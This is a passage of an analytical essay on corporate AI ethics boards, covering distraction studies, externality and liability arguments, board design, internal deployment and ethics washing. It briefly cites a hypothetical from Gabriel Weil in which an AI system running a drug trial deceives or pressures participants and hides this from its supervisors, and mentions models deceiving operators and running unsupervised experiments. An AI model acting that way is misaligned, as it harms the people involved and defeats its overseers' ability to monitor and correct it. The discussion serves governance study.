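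P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one result suggests distraction, the drop of 0.42 in May, for which p was just above 0.05. The drop did not reappear in June, in a larger sample. But the June study was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated all the statements, while each participant in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

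"Do not distract" therefore slightly overstates the results. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in the body of the paper, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction. They also do not seem to have wanted to vindicate people who fear extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post, welcomed the result but complained that Hoes had announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

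### From the public to a boardroom

A survey participant can rate both extinction and bias as very serious, but a board with limited meetings and staff has to divide its time between them. In 2015, by Suleyman's account, Google had only three or four people working on the ethics of AI. If two of them had spent a month on superintelligence, they would have had a month less for everything else, however concerned they remained about privacy. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

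The participants also read five headlines on a single occasion, while a board's members work together for years and discuss what the person writing the agenda chooses. A chair who cares mostly about extinction could leave present harms out of the meetings, and one who cares mostly about user complaints could leave out catastrophic risk, even if no member came to care less about either.

Public opinion makes the second possibility more likely. In all three of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, people worried more about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that harms close to home, such as unemployment and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI, while campaigns centred on extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long. A company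 that answers to its customers will hear far more about its chatbot's behaviour than about loss of control, and will probably pass those priorities on to its board.

Distraction is thus a more realistic worry inside a small board than among the public, but a company can deal with it by hiring more people or setting up a second board. The remaining reason to keep boards to product issues depends on the prediction. Some boards cannot see unreleased models and have no members able to judge them. If a company gives such a board a mandate for extinction risk, outsiders may wrongly assume that somebody is watching for the danger. Such a board should keep to product issues, and the company should say publicly who, if anyone, is responsible for the rest.

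## The case for giving ethics boards responsibility for existential risk

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind because he thought AI was a threat and hoped to steer its development towards safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He told The Guardian that the promise of an ethics board had helped Google win DeepMind, though he said he did not know the details of the negotiations. He called such boards "a partial solution", and thought giving control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to turn out well. The danger he mentioned was an arms race in autonomous weapons, which is far more serious than skewed search results but less serious than extinction.

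In the same article, Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence about the board. He said that because the board was meant for long-term issues, it was "probably more important that it be done well than that it be done quickly". He approved of a company that wanted to "solve intelligence" thinking early about what success would mean, instead of preparing at the last minute. But he also said he did not know what setting up the board involved inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. His defence was reasonable if there was plenty of time and somebody was using it to prepare, but he could not check whether anybody was.

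Neither of them set out a full argument, but we can assemble one from their remarks and from later writers. A few companies make the decisions that could lead to a catastrophe, many of them before any product exists. A company can lose no more than it is worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore take risks that are bad for the world, so someone inside it must have the job of taking the harm to others into account.

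### Who decides, and when

Few dispute that private companies now make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes a shift of power from public to private hands in basic research and datasets as well as in products. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave the developers of general-purpose AI primary responsibility for dealing with its risks. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that even Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

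A model can do damage before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Some of the decisions that worry people most are not about products, such as what behaviour to reward in training or how much of a company's research to hand over to its own models. Christiano expects the danger to grow fastest once AI systems can do all the work of improving AI.

### What a company leaves out of its sums

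An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody who had no part in a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* uses the idea to explain why the company created a trust with the power to appoint some of its directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its actions affect them, but the general public can't. Anthropic thinks AI may have externalities of unprecedented size, up to "fundamental threats to humanity", and that laws and social norms have not yet adapted. It therefore expects the trust to deal with extreme events and stay out of everyday business. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that those that do invest may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

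A hypothetical example shows how far the world's losses can exceed a company's. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a model and earn $50 billion, but the release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. If the catastrophe happens, the company loses only its own $1 trillion value.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $50 billion | $50 billion |
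| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected result | gain of $40 billion | loss of $950 billion |

The release would benefit the company but not society. The company would gain on average if the chance of catastrophe were below 5% ($50 billion divided by $1 trillion), but society would gain only if it were below 0.05%. If the chance were between those two figures, a company that maximised its own value would go ahead when it shouldn't.

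The table leaves out any benefit from the release to anyone but the company. Customers usually gain more than they pay, and a model that found new medicines might be worth far more to the world than to its maker. But the total benefit would have to exceed $1 trillion, twenty times what the company earns, to change the answer.

The size of the catastrophe matters too. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks they considered. But they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, or intangible harm on a similar scale. A company worth $1 trillion could pay $100 billion, so the limit on its losses would make no difference in a catastrophe near that threshold. The survey supports taking catastrophe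 seriously, but it doesn't support the figure of $100 trillion.

Companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters. *Radical Optionality* grants that a catastrophic failure would damage a developer's reputation and invite a regulatory backlash. The example already includes both losses, because the company can't lose more than its whole value, however customers and regulators react.

What the example leaves out is that executives have more than money to lose. In an extinction they would die with everybody else, which ought to make them careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of two companies racing to build AGI, explains why it might not. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, and D the cost of ruin. The company that deploys first invests I and keeps a share 1 − S of the value, so it can expect

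(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The company that comes second can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a company goes first or second, so it cancels out when the company compares the two. Going first is better once V exceeds I / (π(1 − 2S)). Because D does not appear in that threshold, making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race.

This result depends on ruin being equally likely and equally bad whichever company deploys. If one company were much more careful, it would matter who went first. But when the risks are roughly equal, even an ethics board that cared only about human survival would have the same two options as the executives. If it believed that the rival would deploy anyway, it would have little reason to refuse.

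### Should governments decide instead?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure could be a model for others. They came to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*). Two people closely connected with DeepMind's original bargain, Tallinn and Demis Hassabis, now look to governments too. Tallinn had already lost much of his faith in careful companies by April 2023, when he told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and that the best thing governments could do was to limit the computing power developers may use to train new models. That November, while OpenAI's directors were struggling to uphold their dismissal of Sam Altman, he said the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended",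 as quoted in Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). Hassabis has since asked for a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

In the best-known defence of company leadership, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies were better placed than governments to solve the collective problems of AI and had the right incentives to do so. Leung was answering three reasons people give for leaving governance to states: only states have political legitimacy, only they can pass laws, and they exist to provide public goods that nobody else will. Anyone who accepts the externality argument can use Leung's claim that companies are better placed, but not the claim about incentives, because companies with the right ones would not need a board to correct their incentives.

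The other half of the argument, that states are poorly equipped for the job, has held up better. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a US government that vets models with no law authorizing it to and no concrete threshold for blocking one. Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calls the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". According to Just Security, most states are wary of regulating too aggressively because innovation might move elsewhere.

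Ethics boards would still have work to do under a good law. In the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a writer who worked with DeepMind Health points out that legislation is blunt and can only set a minimum standard. The writer wants companies to adopt stronger ethics in addition to regulation, not to avoid it. Bostrom has also come to combine the two. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that corporations build AGI with stronger corporate governance, within a framework that a government defines. According to a comment quoted in *AI #132 Part 2*, he is not very confident in this view and proposed it mainly so that people could compare it with other options.

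Governments have a better claim than companies to the final decision on existential risk, but companies will keep making most decisions until governments have the laws and staff to take over. This justifies an ethics board in the meantime, provided the company does not use it as a reason to oppose those laws.

### Who chose the board?

When AI companies govern themselves, the regulator and the regulated are the same party, and the public has no say in the standards. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* makes this complaint, and Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* argues against trusting either a self-interested company or a "hand-picked corporate consortium". Anthropic's trust illustrates the problem. The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their own successors. They have no financial interest in Anthropic,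 which removes one reason to favour the company but does not make them representatives of the people a catastrophe would harm.

A company that chooses its own overseers may choose people who think alike. The Semafor reporter who covered OpenAI's crisis wrote that three of its six board seats belonged to people with deep ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. OpenAI had denied that any of its directors were effective altruists. The reporter thought the movement had cut itself off from other experts. For instance, many people in AI safety worried about bioterrorism but rarely drew on what biosecurity specialists knew about handling it.

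The legitimacy objection applies when a board approves a model, but not when it stops one. A company doesn't need the public's permission to avoid putting the public at risk, just as a driver doesn't need it to stay at home, so a board can legitimately stop a dangerous model no matter who appointed it. But a board that decides a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable takes that risk on behalf of billions of people who never chose it. Approval by a company-appointed board should therefore not count as the public's consent. This is a serious limit, since most reviews of a model are likely to end in approval.

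### Lending credibility to work that should stop

A company can use a respected board to make dangerous work look responsible. Semafor's reporter wrote that "lip service" to safety had given OpenAI public-relations cover. Early in November 2023, the president of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than competitors such as Meta. Later that month, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and investors were unsure what their shares were worth. OpenAI's unusual governance had made it seem credible before anyone knew how well that governance would work under pressure. Fathom also fears that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding law.

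Critics who want the work to stop altogether also object that, by making each release a little safer, a board may help the work continue. Tallinn has taken this concern seriously. He led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round and considered the company far more safety-conscious than its rivals, but worried that another company would add to the competition. He told Semafor he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing such dangerous work.

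Christiano replies that joining OpenAI's board is "not an endorsement or criticism" of its safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This is a good standard for the public, but a member's disclaimer won't stop investors or politicians from being reassured by that member's presence.

A better reply to critics who call such boards ethics washing is to ask what would happen without the board. If the work would continue anyway, and the board sometimes stopped the worst of it, the reduction in risk could justify the credibility the company gains. If the board never refused anything, the company would gain credibility without reducing risk, and the critics would be right. For someone who thinks nobody should be building these systems, even a board that often blocked releases would be inadequate unless it could also end the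 research behind them.

### Liability and insurance

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the same externality and proposes the textbook remedy of making whoever creates a risk bear its cost. Courts can do this with ordinary damages when the company can afford to pay them. But after a large enough catastrophe, the company would be bankrupt, or there might be no working courts left. Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

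In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

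The punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary ones. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to award such high multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness, though he thinks judges or legislators could change these rules. He also admits that the method works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warning shots.

His method has another problem when applied to the invented company above. A 1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 trillion, which is the company's entire value. A near miss would bankrupt it, as the catastrophe would. The threat of bankruptcy would still deter the company from the release if the total chance of bankruptcy were above 5%, but below that it would go ahead.

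Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A company could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe enough or raised the money to insure itself. The insurer would do much of what supporters of ethics boards want a board to do, with its own money at stake. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private insurance at catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars and describes anything much larger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as all but uninsurable.

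Others have looked to nuclear power for a way around that limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would require only the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own, so that they share the savings from any accident they prevent. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would make insurance compulsory and cap a developer's liability well above what it could pay by itself. Weil rejects the nuclear model of capped liability because the public bears any loss above the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an AI system of unlimited capability, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

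No one can collect under any of these schemes after an extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* avoids this problem by having the company pay a deposit before it deploys, which it would lose if the AGI proved unsafe. Only the company that deploys first risks this deposit, so it doesn't cancel out as the shared cost of ruin does. The threshold for deploying rises to (I + (1 − π)P) / (π(1 − 2S)), where P is the deposit.

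An ethics board cannot change a company's costs in this way, so liability and insurance are the better remedy wherever the company or its insurers could pay. But someone inside the company still has to discover that a model is dangerous and decide what to do, and Weil's insurance requirement would take effect only at deployment. He also accepts that courts could not hold one developer responsible for pushing another into a reckless race. The case for a board is therefore strongest for risks that arise before release and for harms too large for anyone to compensate.

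### From an overseer to a board

The externality argument is a good reason to take the final decision about existential risk away from people who answer only for the company's profits. Because some dangerous decisions come early, the argument also supports letting the overseer see what happens inside the company. But a government inspector could see this too, given access to the company's models and test results. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* surveys what nine types of actor can do to improve AI companies. Management can set up an oversight committee, but workers can also influence management, and investors can replace the directors or sue.

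The premise about a company's losses also counts against a board that depends on the company. In the worked example, a board that stopped the release would spare society an expected loss of $950 billion but cost shareholders an expected gain of $40 billion, which would give them a reason to replace the board or take away its powers. Anthropic's trust was designed to resist this, but its rules let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The argument therefore shows that some overseer is needed, but not that a corporate board can fill that role, because shareholders may be able to overrule the board and a rival may release a similar model anyway.

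## What a board needs in order to change a decision

An ethics board reduces a risk only if the company acts differently because of it. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) divided the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. The paper and its 2024 revision both concentrate on threats to the lives and physical safety of large numbers of people, including unlikely disasters. Neither version compares product issues with long-term safety, so the comparisons below are inferences from their reasoning.

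### Responsibilities and legal structure

The 2023 version lists six jobs for an ethics board. The board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and the publication of research, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk overall, interpret the company's ethical principles, or give whistleblowers someone to turn to. The revised version adds taking measures against extreme risks and selecting some of the company's directors.

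An ethics board that advises the directors could question the company's research priorities, commercial plans, partnerships and choice of investors. New investors who care more about profit, for instance, may gradually pull a company away from safety. Schuett and colleagues expect advice to work best when the ethics board can speak directly to the directors, and the directors take risks seriously and have the means to act.

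They call the decision to release a model or publish research one of the most important points at which to intervene. A board could insist on a staged release, in which the company offers a smaller version first and the larger one only if nobody seriously misuses it. It could also help assess risks by looking for hazards that staff have missed, trying to get round a safety filter, or hiring outside testers. This could backfire if other teams relied on the board and did less thorough work themselves, especially if the board had time only for quick checks.

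The choice of responsibilities matters more for long-term safety than for product issues. A board that reviewed only releases would still come across most product issues, but it would miss decisions about what to train and how staff may use an unreleased model. Taking reports from whistleblowers also matters more for long-term safety, because customers can report a fault in a product, but only staff are likely to know about one in an unreleased model. Schuett and colleagues think this role is very promising, but they warn that a board could easily make things worse for the whistleblower or the company.

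The main structural choice is between an external board, which is a separate legal entity with a contract, and an internal one made up of employees. An external board is more independent, and its contract can bind the company, though few companies will want to give up that much control. It could also serve several companies and build expertise. An internal board is better informed, but its members may suffer for opposing a profitable plan.

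Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what Facebook and Instagram users may post. To keep the board separate from the company, Meta funds a trust, which funds a limited liability company that hires the board's members. A simpler way to combine independence with inside knowledge is for board members to attend research teams' meetings, or for the board to invite engineers to its own meetings, as Microsoft's AI ethics committee does.

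Legal structure also matters more for long-term safety than for near-term product issues. An employee on an internal board may get a biased ranking fixed just by persuading the product's manager. Someone who opposes a model worth billions needs both detailed knowledge of the model and protection from the executives who want to sell it, and neither an internal nor an external board easily provides both.

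### Members, votes and resources

In the revised version of their paper, Schuett and colleagues report that existing boards have between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can take on more cases and include a wider range of people, while a smaller one has better discussions but is harmed more by a single conflict of interest. They recommend that boards choose their own new members so that the company can't gradually change a board's direction. They also recommend that nobody be able to remove a member because of the substance of a decision. Senior members help an advisory board because executives are more likely to listen to them. Celebrities add "glamor", which the company can use for publicity.

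None of the external boards examined seemed to require full-time work. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended, and held two official meetings a year. Two meetings a year is too few for a company developing frontier models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a board on Axon's timetable would have to review some models between meetings or not at all.

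Near-term product issues and long-term safety require different things of a board's members. AI companies often have little contact with the people their products affect most, so a board that deals with bias or bad advice needs members who know those people's circumstances. For long-term safety, technical skill and time matter more. A lawyer who serves part-time can see that a chatbot gave a suicidal user terrible advice, but would struggle to judge whether a test has missed a model's ability to deceive its operators.

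Voting rules affect how easily a board can reach a decision. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if only those present count and seven attend, four are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a demanding majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. A deadlock stops a plan that needs the board's approval, but lets it through if the company may proceed unless the board objects. A board should also be able to call its own meetings at short notice. Meta's gives eight weeks' notice of meetings in person, about half the time between the major releases Gomez and colleagues discuss, but can meet remotely with two days' notice, or less in an emergency.

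A contract can make a board's decisions binding, but a company that breaks it usually has to pay compensation rather than follow the decision. Rights attached to a special class of shares or written into the company's charter are usually easier to enforce. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's, which ruled on posts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has formal powers over releases. A board without such powers can publish its objections, or its members can resign in protest, as nine of the eleven members of Axon's board did in 2022. Employees can also threaten to leave, and shareholders can pressure the directors.

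Binding power matters more when a board works on long-term safety than when it works on product issues, because public pressure works better on products. Anyone can try a biased search engine and complain about it, but the public can't judge a secret model, and a detailed account of what makes it dangerous might help someone misuse it.

The last choice is about money, information and outside expertise. Boards' funding varies from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. If the company pays a board directly, it can use the money as leverage, so Meta funds its board through a trust, several years in advance. Information is harder to secure. A company may withhold a report, delay it, or bury the important part in a long document, and whistleblowers may exaggerate problems. The most objective information probably comes from outside auditors and from internal audit, a team of employees who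 check the company's risk management and report directly to the board of directors.

Resources, especially information, matter more for long-term safety than for near-term product issues. Users, journalists and academics can test a released product, and a board can read their findings. But nearly everything a board knows about an unreleased model comes from the company.

Schuett and colleagues' paper is conceptual and does not test any of this. It draws on corporate governance and the history of a few boards, but does not compare how boards of different designs performed or measure whether any board reduced a risk. Schuett and colleagues admit that no design suits every company, that most ethics boards support or duplicate the work of other bodies, and that much depends on whether the members are willing and able to do the job. Their five design choices are a useful checklist of ways a board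 can fail, but a board that gets all five right could still have no effect.

### What experts say about board-level oversight

Surveys provide some evidence about a related body, a risk committee of company directors. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023 that asked 92 experts to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI. Fifty-one replied, 25 of whom worked at such companies. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table leaves out neutral answers and "I don't know", and some questions were optional.

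| Practice | Number who answered | Agreed | Disagreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 1.29 |
| Risk committee of the directors | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 1.39 |
| Chief risk officer (an executive in charge of risk) | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 1.38 |
| Treating internal deployment like external deployment | 36 | 77.8% | 8.3% | 0.97 |

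Support for a risk committee was 81.1%, below the average of 85.2% for the practices on the list. The researchers suspect that agreement was high because the statements were abstract. They also chose participants who worked on AGI safety and governance, and did not ask them for reasons. The survey shows that these experts wanted directors to oversee risk, but not that they expected a committee to change any particular decision. Ethics boards were not on the list. When the researchers asked what was missing, one person suggested independent safety and ethics advisory boards and two suggested internal review boards.

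A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked 76 experts from a wider range of fields, including discrimination, democracy and critical infrastructure, about 27 ways to reduce risk. They emphasised external scrutiny, testing for dangers in advance, and transparency. All three could help an ethics board, but none of them requires a company to have one.

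Companies' published policies lag behind what the experts in 2023 wanted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only written frameworks, and companies may do more or less than they write down.

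According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must now report assessments of their risk management to their directors or an equivalent body. The code lets each company decide who carries out the assessments.

### Influence as a chain

To change a decision, an ethics board must see the plan, understand it and advise against it, and the company must then comply. The chance of success is found by multiplying together the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

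The figures in this table are invented. The product issue might be a new chatbot feature that gives unsafe advice, and the long-term issue might be a plan to let an unreleased model run experiments with little supervision.

| Step | Product issue | Long-term issue | Long-term issue, with a binding veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board sees the matter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The board understands it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
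| The board advises against the plan | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The company complies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The board changes the decision | 0.216 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |

Without a veto, the board would change about one in five of the harmful product plans but only one in 44 of the harmful long-term plans, which makes it 9.6 times as likely to succeed on the product issue. If both issues take the same amount of the board's time, the long-term issue is the better use of that time only if changing the plan would avoid more than 9.6 times as much harm.

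This comparison has to weight each harm by its probability. Suppose the chatbot feature is certain to cause $10 million of harm, while the experiments carry a one in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the experiments is $1 billion, or 100 times as much, so the board should work on them despite its poor odds of changing the decision. If the risk were one in 100,000, the expected harm would be only $10 million, and the chatbot would be the better use of the board's time. The two would be equally worthwhile at a risk of about one in 10,400. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely, so two sensible board members could disagree about which to take up.

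A binding veto would triple the board's chance of success on the long-term issue, from 0.0225 to 0.0675, but that is still less than a third of its chance on the product issue without a veto. The main limit would then be that the board sees only 30% of these matters. Even if the company always complied, the board's chance would be only 0.075. Seeing 90% of the matters, without a veto, would also raise its chance to 0.0675. With both the veto and that access, its chance would be 0.2025, almost as high as on the product issue.

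A veto could also make the board less likely to see a matter. Managers have little reason to avoid a board whose advice they can ignore, but if the board can stop a project, they have a reason to describe the project vaguely or start it before anyone asks. If the chance of seeing the matter fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the veto would bring no benefit. A company that gives its board a veto should also give it a right to information that doesn't depend on the managers whose plans it reviews.

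The chain leaves out some of a board's influence. Staff may drop a plan because they expect the board to object, so a board can change a decision without ever seeing the plan. This is more likely if staff know from earlier cases what the board will refuse.

### Why internal deployment is hard to see

Outsiders soon notice some of a released model's faults, and the company often responds to their criticism. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment "generates no such signals". A model used internally may also be configured differently from the public version, have more access to the company's systems, and do more consequential work. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must send trial plans and results to the US regulator before and during testing, when the risks are least understood.

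A release also has a date, which gives a board an obvious time to review it, whereas internal use may grow gradually. A few engineers might ask a new model to check their code, then let it write some, and eventually let it start experiments overnight. Each step may seem too small to bring to a board, even though the last is the kind of decision that people worried about loss of control would most want reviewed.

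In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* concluded that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced systems "appears absent". This has improved a little since then. Stelling and colleagues note that California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal deployment, but a published framework does not ensure that an ethics board hears about any particular use. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that the outside checks companies commission still mostly leave out the risks of using a model internally before its release.

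An internal board has an advantage in noticing gradual changes because its members work where the model is running. Any board could also have reviews start automatically, for example whenever a model gets permission to change important code or launch a training run without a person's approval. Internal auditors could then check the company's access records to see whether staff followed the rule. Without such a rule, the board depends on somebody deciding that a gradual change has become important enough to mention.

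### What counts as an effect

An ethics board has an effect when the company would have decided differently without it. The company might cancel or delay a project, add a safeguard, or limit who can use a model. The effect can also be bad. A board could stop a useful safety experiment, or its approval could encourage executives to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

A board's effect on a decision is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the board. Some evidence comes much closer to proof than the rest, and the table ranks it from weakest to strongest.

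| Evidence | What we learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A stated mandate | The company says the board may consider the issue | Whether the board has ever done so |
| Records of meetings | The members have discussed the issue | Whether they took a position in time to matter |
| Published advice | The board took a position | Whether the company followed it |
| A change that follows the advice | The company did what the board wanted | Whether it would have done so anyway |
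| A documented reversal | The company had settled on a plan and dropped or changed it because the board objected | Whether the new decision lasted and reduced the harm |

The hardest step for a board is going from changing a decision to reversing it. A company may withdraw a product in the same week that its board objects, but do so because of bad press, a lawsuit or a staff revolt. To show that the board caused the reversal, the company would need a record of its plan from before the review, the board's objection, and the reasons for the final decision. If these contained secrets, the company could publish them a year or two later or let an outside auditor read them.

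This ranking favours product issues, because products leave more public evidence. If a board persuaded a company not to train a dangerous model, outsiders might never learn that the model had been proposed. So the lack of a documented reversal on a long-term issue is only weak evidence that a board has failed, particularly at a secretive company. But a company can't expect credit for successes that outsiders can't check, and if it publishes only the board's broad mandate, we have little reason to think the board has any effect.

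### Ethics washing

Critics of ethics boards often suspect that companies never meant them to have an effect. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), companies use ethics washing to avoid public scrutiny and any regulation that would demand real concessions. On this view, a board may serve the company's purpose without changing any decisions, as long as it reassures customers or persuades politicians that they needn't act.

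Some of the accusers have worked on AI ethics themselves. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where his task was to develop "red lines" that AI applications should not cross. He later described the group as a case of ethics washing, so the charge extends beyond bodies that companies set up.

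*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics washing as ethics turning into "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Companies publish pages about their values, while release dates and partnerships determine what they do. The paper also cites research on "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at technology companies, who tend to treat ethics as process management. These employees may be sincere, but a company can use a board for publicity even if every member believes in the work.

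The opposite mistake is to dismiss all ethical work by companies as a sham. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) calls this "ethics bashing" and says that imprecise criticism of ethics washing sometimes comes close to it. It also takes ethics washing seriously, including the hiring of in-house philosophers who have little power over company policy, and calls for ethics to inform law, policy and the design of technology. So giving an ethics board little power is not by itself proof of bad faith. A company might start with an advisory board because it doesn't yet know what a stronger one should do.

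A board that exists for show and a weak but sincere one can have the same record of meetings, reports and unchanged decisions. The best way to tell them apart is by how the company treats the board's weakness. A sincere company should describe the board's powers accurately and not present advice as independent control. It should give members the test results they ask for or explain why it can't. It should also keep the board after an unwelcome recommendation, and give it more access or authority if the board misses a serious problem. Ethics washing is more likely if the company cites the board when arguing against regulation but keeps it away from the decisions the regulation would cover.

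Giving a board binding powers is another sign of sincerity, because a company interested only in its reputation would rather not limit its own freedom. Refusing to grant such powers is weaker evidence of insincerity, since executives may honestly believe that a board would make worse decisions than they do. But they could still publish the board's advice and their reasons for rejecting it, which would restrict them far less than giving the board a veto.

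## What advisory boards have done on product issues

The AI ethics board at Axon, an American company that sells body cameras and Tasers to the police, left the fullest public record of any advisory board. It worked from 2018 to 2022 and published much of its advice, and Axon often replied in public. Most of the members eventually resigned and wrote an account of their dispute with the company. Nearly everything the board dealt with was a near-term product issue, so its experience is a good test of whether such issues are as manageable as supporters of product-focused boards assume.

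### Axon's policing board

Axon wanted its AI ethics board to advise it on new AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board then had eleven members, including lawyers, computer scientists and people with a background in law enforcement. One member, Miles Brundage, had distinguished near-term from long-term issues in a 2017 careers guide and later headed policy research at OpenAI.

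Axon picked the board's first members itself. It also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined. In April 2018 a coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP wrote to the new board that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition on body cameras acceptable. It also thought an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. The board printed the letter in its report and admitted that its membership was not as diverse as it should be.

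The board had no veto, but Axon gave it unusually good information. The company promised to talk to the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Board members sent written questions to engineers, and in 2019 the members reported that Axon had always given them the information they asked for. Staff could take ethical concerns to a board member or to a designated employee outside the AI team's chain of command.

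Axon's presentations took up so much of the board's first meetings that members had little time to talk among themselves. Members also once heard about a product only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. Axon then started sending briefings in advance and fitting the meetings to its development schedule. It also asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board, and gave it $20,000 towards the cost. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board.

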